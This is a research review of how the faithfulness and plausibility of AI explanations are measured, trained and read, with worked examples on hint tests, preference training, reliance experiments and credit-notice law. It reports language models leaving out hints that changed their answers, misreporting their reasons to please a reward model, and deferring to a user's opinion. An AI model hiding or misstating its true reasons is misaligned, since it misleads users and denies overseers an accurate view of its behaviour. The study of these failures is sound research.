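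The paper's other argument is that a model that leaves out a hint once may mention it on another attempt. The researchers sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. If *n* responses switched to the hinted answer and *c* of those mentioned the hint, then

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma's score was close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the question's metadata or marked by black squares, extra samples made little difference.

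But the score can rise a lot even if the model usually omits the hint. Suppose 100 responses switch and 10 of them mention it. One response has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, but a set of 16 has an 84% chance of including at least one mention. A score of 0.9 could come from a model that omits the hint about 87% of the time, and most users read only one response. The paper attributes much of the omission to tight token limits, but this experiment increased the number of chains without making them longer. It shows that the model can mention the hint but doesn't explain why it usually omits it.

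The objection does justify more careful wording. "The chain omitted the hint" is a finding, but calling the chain unfaithful is an interpretation that depends on how much the hint affected the answer. The completeness requirement set by Barez and colleagues covers every critical cause, so a chain fails it by omitting a hint that decided the answer, but not by omitting a minor influence.

### Tests that need the model to make mistakes

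A hint test works only if the hint changes the model's answer, and the paired questions used by Arcuschin and colleagues work only if the model contradicts itself. Mayne and colleagues argue that both failures will disappear as models improve, leaving nothing for these tests to measure. They call this the vanishing signal problem and quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

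If a hint changes 200 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in 40% of them, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With only 10 changed answers, it is about 30 points, and a researcher might mistake a lack of evidence for an improvement in faithfulness. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two unfaithful pairs show that it rarely contradicted itself on easy comparisons, but they are little evidence about its explanations when it was consistent.

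Young still found more than 10,000 switched answers in 2026, and researchers can also use harder questions or train a model to exploit hints, as Anthropic did. These failures therefore won't necessarily disappear, although any particular set of questions will probably become less useful.

Mayne and colleagues offer their normalized simulatability gain as a replacement. It doesn't require the model to make mistakes, since even a perfect model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes. But it could become very noisy as predictors improve, because it divides by their error rate without explanations. If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation, an error of one percentage point in their accuracy with explanations changes the gain by about 3 points. If they are already right 95% of the time, the same error changes it by 20 points.

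They also say that the gain measures the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. They do not know whether a model that explains itself well on ordinary questions would still do so when it had a reason to hide its reasoning.

### Several claims in one highlight

Shanklin and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes instead from how people interpret explanations. People can agree that an explanation should describe the model accurately and still disagree about what the explanation means. For example, highlighting could mean that the marked words were necessary for the answer or that they were sufficient for it, and the reader can't tell which from the highlighting alone.

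To make these choices visible, they write each test as a formula with three parts:

faithfulness of *e* = *A*[*ℓ*(*x*′)], with the comparisons *x*′ drawn from *ν*

Here *e* is the explanation. The distribution *ν* determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, the rule *ℓ* determines what counts in the explanation's favor in each comparison, and *A* combines the results into one number. They rewrote eight existing tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Four of the eight look like this, with signs arranged so that a higher result is always better:

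| Test | Comparisons | Result of each comparison | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the highlighted words | *s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*) | There is only one |
| Comprehensiveness | Everything except the highlighted words | *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′) | There is only one |
| Infidelity | Inputs with specified changes | Minus the squared error of the predicted change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | The actual drop, paired with the drop the explanation suggests | Correlation |

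Infidelity penalizes an explanation whose predicted score drops are all too large by the same factor, but faithfulness correlation doesn't. For example, if an explanation predicts drops of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the actual drops are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice as large as it should be. This error matters to someone who wants to know how far the score will fall, but not to a developer who only wants to know which words matter more.

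In the film-review example, highlight A is right if marking words means that they are enough, and highlight B is right if it means that they are needed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no test is correct for every purpose, and that anyone choosing a test should justify each of the three parts by how people will use the explanation. In their case study of the notices that lenders send when they refuse credit, they examine only the choice of comparisons and leave the other two parts for future work.

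Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests they rewrote share one idea of faithfulness but measure different things about it. They distinguish this kind of disagreement from two others. People might have rival ideas of faithfulness, for example if one person requires a match with the internal computation and another only with the model's behavior. Or people might agree on exactly what to measure but use imperfect ways of measuring it.

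This argument is convincing for highlights, but the conclusion follows partly from how the framework is defined. The framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so it leaves out methods that alter the model and the view that faithfulness requires looking inside it. The paper also doesn't apply the framework to free-text explanations.

Some tests seem to be poor measurements, because differences in what they measure can't explain all the bad results. The filler test measures whether the text of an explanation affects the answer, not whether it gives the right reason. That could account for scores near 0.50 in the validation study, but it doesn't easily account for 0.824 with one model and 0.280 with another.

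### Degrees of faithfulness

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg called for grading faithfulness instead of simply labeling a method "faithful" or "unfaithful". For example, a method might identify the decisive words in 95% of film reviews without negation but in only 40% of those with it. Reporting both rates shows where the method is useful and where it fails, which a single label or an average would hide.

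The validation study gives some support to graded scores. With Qwen, all four tests by Lanham and colleagues did better in every task when they used changes in probability instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Much of the gap comes from counting ties as failures, but a test that produces mostly ties is of little use for choosing between explanations.

A graded score still has to measure how true a particular claim is. Highlight A scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, and the average of the two scores would have no obvious meaning.

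### What readers take an explanation to claim

In their later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation should be faithful to the meaning people give it. They reached this view by considering systems in which one model (the selector) picks out words and another (the predictor) receives only those words. The highlighted words in these systems count as faithful by construction.

Suppose the selector classifies each review itself, then highlights words near the end if the review is negative and near the beginning if it is positive. The predictor learns to use only the position of the highlighted words, not their meaning. The highlight contains everything the predictor used, but a reader will assume that the meaning of the words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

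They checked whether real systems could be using such signals by training another classifier to guess the system's decision from the pattern of highlighting, without the words. It guessed correctly 69% of the time for one system that classified film reviews, compared with 50% by chance, but only 54% of the time for another. This shows that the pattern contained information about the decision, and that nothing in the usual definition of a faithful highlight prevents a system from using it. As they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the predictor used the pattern, because reviewers might tend to put complaints in different places from praise.

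In another of their examples, a selector receives the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." It classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which then gives a negative verdict based on that word. A reader would think the system had made an innocent mistake, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the verdict.

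According to Jacovi and Goldberg, readers might take a highlight to be either a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or evidence, chosen afterwards to support the decision. A system with a selector and a predictor can't guarantee either one, because the selector may make a hidden decision before it chooses the highlight.

They propose a system that guarantees only the second. One model predicts from the full text, a selector picks out some words, and the first model must reach the same decision from those words alone. In the film-review example, highlight A would pass this check with its score of 0.85, and highlight B would fail with 0.40. The system doesn't guarantee that A includes everything the model used, so A would pass even though the score is still 0.80 after A is deleted.

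Two people may take the same highlight to make different claims about the model. But whether a given claim is true depends only on the model's behavior or computation, so faithfulness doesn't depend on the reader in the way plausibility does. A developer can remove much of the ambiguity by printing the claim beside the highlight, for example "The model gives the same verdict from these words alone", which anyone with access to the model can check.

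## What happens when explanations are selected for how convincing they are?

Language models learn which explanations to write partly from people's preferences, and designers often choose how to present explanations by asking which version people like. Selecting explanations this way might make them less faithful, and it might also make readers worse at judging the answers being explained.

### What training rewards

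*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that current training favors plausibility. A language model first learns to predict trillions of words that people wrote, so its explanations resemble human ones by default. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. People prefer responses that seem coherent, so on this view the training effectively optimizes for plausibility.

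Neither stage rewards faithfulness, because the people comparing responses can't see how the model reached its answer.

Agarwal and colleagues say that most evaluations of self-explanations also focus on plausibility. Their example is the 2023 experiment by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, which doesn't fit the claim very well because it measured simulatability.

Training could leave faithfulness unrewarded without reducing it. Agarwal and colleagues only posit that human feedback could work against faithful explanations, and they don't test this. A conflict arises when a model's real reason looks worse than a false one. Suppose the position model admits that it chose the first option in 20% of its explanations and prints the copper tree in the other 80%. A developer samples two explanations for each answer and keeps the one that a rater prefers, and the rater picks the tree over the admission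 90% of the time. The admission survives if both samples are admissions, or if the samples differ and the rater makes the unusual choice:

0.2² + (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.072

One round of selection has cut the share of faithful explanations from 20% to about 7%. If the premise model wrote the same mixture of texts, the same selection would make its explanations more faithful, because for that model the tree is true and the admission is false. The effect of selection therefore depends on how often a model's real reasons are also the most convincing.

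The few direct tests have had mixed results. Pedro Ferreira, Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov reported in 2025 that preference training can reduce faithfulness, because a model can earn a high score by misreporting its reasons in a way that suits the reward model. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, cite work by Teague McMillan and colleagues in which training on human feedback improved faithfulness in some settings. Selecting explanations for plausibility can evidently make them less faithful, but these results don't establish that it usually does.

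### Rewarding both criteria at once

Before chatbots became common, researchers had already tried to train systems for both criteria, using highlights from fairly small text classifiers. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, trained a classifier together with an extractor, a model that scores each word for the highlight. Training minimized a weighted sum of three penalties:

total loss = task loss + *α*_f × faithfulness loss + *α*_p × plausibility loss

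The task loss penalizes wrong answers. The plausibility loss penalizes highlights that differ from the words annotators marked. The faithfulness loss penalizes poor results on the two deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The weights *α*_f and *α*_p set how much faithfulness and plausibility count.

To compare methods across five datasets, Chan and colleagues rescaled every score so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1. Among the methods that learned from annotators' highlights, the version of UNIREX trained only for plausibility scored highest on plausibility and lowest on faithfulness. Versions trained for both scored at or near the top on plausibility and moderately on faithfulness. The rescaled scores don't show how large these differences are, since a method can score 0 by being only slightly worse than the rest.

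The raw scores from one of the datasets show no trade-off at all:

| Trained for | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 0.292 | 0.171 | 0.481 |
| Both, with a separate extractor | 0.319 | 0.167 | 0.858 |
| Both, with a shared text encoder | 0.302 | 0.113 | 0.826 |

The comparison is imperfect because the version trained only for faithfulness took its highlights from a fixed formula instead of a trained extractor. But adding the plausibility penalty clearly didn't ruin the other scores.

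UNIREX achieves this partly by changing the classifier. With a separate extractor, the extractor learns only to match the annotators' highlights, and the classifier learns to depend on whatever the extractor highlights. This training would push the classifier that associates sequels with bad reviews to rely on "dull" and "lifeless", so highlighting those words would then accurately explain its predictions. That may well produce a better classifier, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how an existing model works.

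Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, changed the method so that the extractor could also learn from the faithfulness penalty. They tested it on a task where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Training on both criteria raised comprehensiveness from 0.243 to 0.329, lowered sufficiency (where lower is better) from 0.205 to 0.059, and raised token F1 against the annotators' highlights from 0.254 to 0.792. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.5% to 90.3%. Even the version trained only for plausibility still scored high on faithfulness, contrary to what Chan and colleagues had found with UNIREX.

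On a set of commonsense questions, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini tried nine combinations of the two weights and found a slight inverse relationship between the criteria. So the trade-off seems to depend on the task and the system, and it can be small where it appears.

Their results for wrong answers are less encouraging. When the classifier was wrong about a sentence pair, the highlights still overlapped fairly well with the annotators' (a token F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.80 when it was right), but sufficiency was about three times worse (0.157 instead of 0.049). A person looking at a sensible highlight would therefore get little warning that the classifier had relied on something else.

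Both papers also evaluate their systems with the same deletion tests used for the training penalty. A system can learn to do well on those tests without becoming more faithful in other respects. Faithfulness tests often disagree, so the gains may not carry over to a different test.

In a 2025 study, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues scored the medical explanations of six language models for plausibility and faithfulness. General-purpose models tended to do better overall than models specialized in medicine, though their faithfulness was inconsistent. Comparing finished models can't show whether training for one criterion harmed the other, because the models also differ in size, data and other ways.

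### Training a model to disclose what changed its answer

More recent attempts reward language models directly for faithful explanations. Cheah and colleagues turned the insertion test into a reward, adding a word or phrase to each question. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. With the word "secretly" added, the model might answer that Jordan wants to take credit. Its new explanation should then mention the secrecy.

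The model earns a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Rewarding both matters because a model could pass many hint tests by mentioning everything. The evaluation metric is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. If 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6.

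They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For randomly chosen words, the correlation rose from roughly zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For phrases such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607. It also gives those two figures for a different experiment, in which the models learned only to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether a phrase had changed their answer. One pair is probably a copying error, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

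Models trained only on the yes-or-no question learned to recognize influential words but still didn't mention them in their explanations. Recognizing an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, at least in models of this size.

The skill also transferred poorly between kinds of influence. After Llama was trained on random words, its correlation for users' opinions was 0.178, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. The rewards were based on answers the models gave before training, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the final evaluation used those answers or new ones, so part of the gain may reflect changed answers.

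Cheah and colleagues did not measure plausibility, so their experiment doesn't show whether the more faithful explanations were less convincing. They did find that explanations became shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence. A short explanation has less room for irrelevant details, but it may also be less informative.

### Large gains on hints, small gains elsewhere

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained much larger models, including one with 235 billion parameters. Their method rewards a chain of thought if it helps another model predict what the first would have answered to a changed question:

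1. Add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and record the model's chain of thought and answer.
2. Remove the cue and record the new answer.
3. Have a second model, the simulator, read the original chain of thought and predict the new answer.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its chain of thought to say whether the cue mattered.
5. Train on the chains that led to correct predictions, and against those that didn't.

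With planted cues, the improvement was about 35 points on a measure that combines two rates. Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator recognizes, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

On one set of questions about sentence pairs, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. If specificity was 97% throughout, the G-mean rose from √(0.12 × 0.97) ≈ 0.34 to √(0.87 × 0.97) ≈ 0.92.

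In one example, the model was as deferential to the user after training as before, but it now acknowledged this in its chain of thought. The user describes eating a donut that her husband was saving, asks whether this was morally unacceptable, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model answered "no" without mentioning her opinion. Afterwards, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say "yes", then wrote that it would adjust its response to fit her view, and answered "no".

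This was the intended result, since the method rewards disclosing a cue and does not penalize using it. The simulator's predictions from the answer alone hardly improved, which suggests that the training mainly changed the text. Training can also reduce disclosure without changing the behavior, if it penalizes the content of the reasoning text.

Hase and Potts also tried ordinary related questions, such as asking which option is "least" likely instead of "most". The simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, and the chain of thought gave no extra help. Karvonen and colleagues take the gap between this result and the 35-point gain in hint settings as evidence that hint settings may overstate how well a method works in general.

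The two numbers aren't on the same scale, though. If a cue changes 10 answers in 100, raising recall from 12% to 87% adds only 7.5 points to plain accuracy, even though the G-mean rises by almost 60. The contrast is still large, and other results support the same conclusion. Hase and Potts found no transfer between training on cues and training on ordinary questions. Training also did little for cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. It raised the G-mean on those from 53% to 57%, but from 34% to 72% on cues that argue for an option.

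### Accepting a wrong answer is a different failure

Experiments on readers mostly test whether people accept wrong answers, which is called over-reliance. This can happen even when the explanation is perfectly faithful, because a model can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong answer.

The training experiments by Chan, Ghasemi Madani, Cheah and Hase and their colleagues all measured faithfulness in some way. The main experiments on readers did not, so they can show whether convincing explanations make people less careful, but not whether the explanations misdescribe the model.

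In an influential early study published in 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed on decisions made with an AI's help. If this holds generally, designers can't assume that the explanation users rate highest is the one that will help users most.

Later evidence is more mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students had to find the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) with the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 with the answer, then rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

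With the explanation, participants were more confident but no more accurate. The increase in confidence was small, and some of it could have come from thinking about the same puzzle again, since no group made a third attempt without an explanation.

### When explanations help people correct an AI

Cohen and colleagues then ran two larger experiments in which the AI was right on six of ten questions. One used the visual puzzles and the other reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Each group had 20 students. Some groups saw a written explanation, while others saw the probability the AI gave each option.

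| Questions and support | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT questions, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT questions, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, students given written explanations corrected the AI less than half as often as those given probabilities. The difference across the four kinds of support was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055), so this is not strong evidence that explanations hide errors. Each percentage in the right-hand column is based on 80 responses from 20 people.

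The groups also saw predictions from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers and written explanations, while a network built for such puzzles produced the probabilities, so one model's errors may have been easier to correct. Overall accuracy differed much less than error correction did. It was 0.6 × 84.2 + 0.4 × 16.2 ≈ 57.0% for students with written explanations and 60.5% for those with probabilities.

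The LSAT experiment gave the opposite result. Students who saw written explanations agreed most often with the AI's correct answers and most often corrected its wrong ones. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the AI's answer. The paper prints the same test statistic for error correction and accuracy, which suggests that one was copied by mistake, but separate comparisons support the advantage in accuracy.

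The results probably differ because people can check a verbal argument against a verbal question, but with a visual puzzle they first have to translate a sentence about shapes and rotations back into the picture. Cohen and colleagues also suggest this, but note that the models, the quality of the explanations and the spread of the probabilities differed between the experiments too.

In both experiments, students were most accurate with the support they rated highest for understanding, clarity and trust, which complicates the finding by Buçinca and colleagues. Ratings can therefore point to the right design, but a researcher has to measure performance to know when they do.

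### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested what readers notice when an AI's reasoning is flawed. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. The researchers either left the reasoning intact or edited it to omit an important step, contradict itself or invent a detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" or "definitely" and "obvious".

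| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people overlooked missing steps. The 39.4% detection rate is only 24 points above the rate at which people reported errors in intact reasoning. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common flaw in the reasoning of six models they examined, so readers may encounter this flaw most often even though they notice it least. Some participants probably thought the missing step was too obvious to state, which is often a reasonable assumption.

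People who missed a flaw gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 from people who saw intact reasoning, while those who noticed a flaw gave it 1.99. This doesn't establish that noticing the flaw lowered their trust, because someone who disagrees with a verdict may look harder for mistakes or be quicker to report one. Even the group that saw intact reasoning gave an average rating below the middle of the scale, so calling these readers trusting would be an overstatement.

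Tone had a smaller effect. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These figures appear to combine flawed and intact reasoning, because all three are well below the 58% average for flawed reasoning. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not there were any, rather than specifically worse at finding real ones.

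Park and colleagues say they study how people read explanations, regardless of whether the explanations are faithful. Their edits introduced logical and factual errors, which readers can in principle detect from the text and picture.

### The formats people prefer

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. GPT-5 solved each problem in every format, and the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the texts. Fifty participants looked for errors, rated the formats and chose a favorite. These are the results for the three most popular formats:

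| Format | Chosen as favorite | False alarms on correct reasoning | Located the planted error | Would rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, followed by its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but are better at finding errors in plain reasoning. The preference gap is only two people, 13 (26%) versus 11 (22%). The error rates rest on few judgments. Each participant judged one text per format, some with errors and some without, so false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would fit 2 and 5 mistakes in 26 judgments. On questions about Wikipedia passages, only two of the six formats contained planted errors, so the figures for locating errors don't all cover the same tasks.

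The participants' opinions were also better than the conclusion suggests. They rated plain reasoning as the easiest format to understand and the one they would rely on most, and more of them named it best for detecting errors than any other format. The format that most people thought best for locating errors, a series of smaller problems, came second on that measure. Its high rate of false alarms is a problem, but people who look more carefully may report more of both real errors and false ones.

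Lim and colleagues, like Park and colleagues, don't treat the reasoning texts as faithful records of the model's computation.

### Persuasion, and explanations that change nothing

Other experiments made the explanations deliberately persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people's reliance on an AI varied with the kind of explanation, but their accuracy did not change. A follow-up analysis suggests that accuracy did not change because much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. People relied more on correct predictions than on wrong ones, but the distinction was clearest when they saw no explanation. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so its findings need a separate test.

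Explanations don't always have such effects. Sun compared people who received an explanation of an AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. Their average confidence was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale, and the groups did not differ in how much they said they relied on the AI. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations and looked at them, but accepted about as much of the AI's advice with them as without them.

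What an explanation argues for may matter more than whether one is given. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the AI was right on half of the questions, and participants had a stake in judging its answers correctly. Seeing the model's reasoning, or an explanation written after the answer, led them to accept more answers, including wrong ones. Participants who saw points both for and against the answer accepted wrong answers least often, and the share of answers they accepted was closest to the AI's true accuracy. With only 25 people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the approach is easy to test because a model can argue against its own answer as easily as for it.

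## Which criterion matters for which use?

An explanation has to be faithful when the reader wants to learn about the model, but not when they want to learn about the subject of the question. A student can learn from the position model's copper tree why spoon handles get warm, but the same tree would mislead a developer who wants to know why the model answered "yes".

### Debugging and bias audits

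A developer looking into a wrong answer needs to know what caused it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how highlights can show whether the model focused on the wrong part of the input or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. The two faults have different remedies. This works only if the highlight is faithful. If the classifier that associates sequels with bad reviews produces a highlight on "dull" and "lifeless", the developer will see nothing to fix.

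Barez and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. If the car's chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead", engineers will investigate why the system missed the cyclist instead of why it chose the wrong label.

Implausible explanations can be especially useful here. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, but the model relies on something like the weekday of the appointment. A doctor who saw the real reason would reject the prediction at once, and a developer would know what to look for in the training data.

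A bias audit checks whether something that shouldn't matter affected a decision. Even if everything an explanation says is accurate, it can fail this purpose by leaving out one factor, so completeness is the most important part of faithfulness here. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani with 47 law students, in which explanations that hid a bail model's unfairness increased the students' trust in it.

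Faithful explanations matter most to auditors who can't run the model or don't know which factor to change. Other auditors can test the model without relying on its explanations. For example, swapping the genders in the driving dilemmas revealed an influence that neither model's explanation mentioned.

### Reasons required by law

Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must send an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices as their case study. The rules require a kind of faithfulness, but they don't prescribe any single method for selecting the reasons.

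According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, but doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can meet these requirements without describing the model's computation.

The law's purposes also call for faithfulness. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state the basis of their decisions, but this won't work if a lender can substitute a harmless reason for the real one. The notices are also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their next application.

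The US rules have changed recently, but this duty remains. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that lenders must give accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. In April 2026, it removed Regulation B's "effects test", which had covered practices with discriminatory effects. Shanklin and colleagues report that the new rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and that the official interpretation still stands.

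#### Choosing the principal reasons

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later applied to patent it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their risk scores among the factors.

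To find each factor's share, the procedure starts from the reference profile and switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time. It records how much each switch changes the score and averages the results over every possible order. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show how this can go wrong when factors interact. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

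| Factor | Share under the procedure | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and recent inquiries. Suppose the applicant's score is 3.5 above the cutoff and the bank has the wrong figure for their use of credit. Correcting that figure would get them the loan, but the notice gives them no reason to check it. Correcting either listed factor alone would not be enough.

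Ranking factors by the last column isn't always better. Suppose a penalty of 4 applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Correcting only one changes nothing, so each would score 0 even though together they account for the whole penalty. The Wells Fargo procedure would give each a share of 2. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't settle how to treat interactions, and that a lender using the procedure needs to justify its choice.

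They are more definite about the reference profile. The bank's illustration uses a strong applicant, at the favorable 75th percentile on every input. One of the regulation's examples instead uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and Shanklin and colleagues prefer this kind of reference.

Suppose an applicant has a four-year credit history and uses 80% of their available credit, while barely approved applicants average five years and 50%. The applicant's main problem is probably heavy credit use when compared with that group, but it may be the short history when compared with someone who has a 20-year history. Denial notices based on either comparison could describe the model accurately, but the first comparison is more useful to someone who wants to know what kept them from being approved.

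#### European rights to an explanation

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check (C-203/22). The court held that under EU data protection law, the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation therefore has to be faithful, but it also has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

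The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Anyone who can run the model can test such a claim by changing the input. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article sets no test of faithfulness, but an explanation that gets the system's role wrong can hardly be meaningful.

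People who want to contest a decision also need faithful explanations of it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that classifies a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. It first highlights part of the text, then bases its verdict on that part. If it highlights only "nice", nobody can verify a claim that the product's sturdiness made no difference, because words outside the highlight may have influenced which words it highlighted.

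### Teaching and checking an answer

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that students need plausible explanations. When a student asks a model for the value of 5!, a faithful explanation might be that the model had memorized the answer. They point out that this wouldn't help the student, who needs to see that 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.

A student needs more than a plausible explanation, though. Suppose a model explains that 0! = 1 because zero always counts as one in multiplication. A student might find this convincing, and the answer is right, but the rule would also make 5 × 0 equal 5. A good explanation for teaching is valid, starts from true premises and is clear enough to follow. It can do all this without describing how the model got the answer.

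The same is true of a proof that someone uses to check an answer. An entailment tree written after the answer works for this, even if it comes from the position model. Someone who can confirm that copper is a metal, that metals conduct heat and that the spoon is in hot soup has good reason to believe that the handle gets warm.

The reader has to check the premises as well as the steps. The proof that a rabbit has six legs is valid, and its only error is the premise that animals have six legs. In an unfamiliar subject, a reader may be unable to spot a false premise and then has to rely on the source of the proof.

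A successful check also covers only one answer. The copper tree gives no reason to trust the position model's answer to the next question.

### Advice to a decision-maker

A doctor or manager who gets advice from a model has to decide whether to follow it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* proves that if the model's explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, a person working with the model can't be more accurate than both the person alone and the model alone.

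A simple case shows why. Let *A* be the AI's accuracy, *H* the person's accuracy without help, and *q* the share of the AI's answers that the person accepts. If the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and otherwise relies on their own judgement, then

team accuracy = *q* × *A* + (1 − *q*) × *H*

With *A* = 80%, *H* = 70% and *q* = 90%, the team gets 72% + 7% = 79%. The result lies between 70% and 80% for any *q*, so the person would do best to accept everything.

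Now suppose the explanations help the person accept 95% of the right answers and only 40% of the wrong ones. Accepted right answers make up 76% of all answers. The person rejects 16% of the answers, and if they get 70% of those questions right, the team gets about 87% right overall, which is better than either member does alone.

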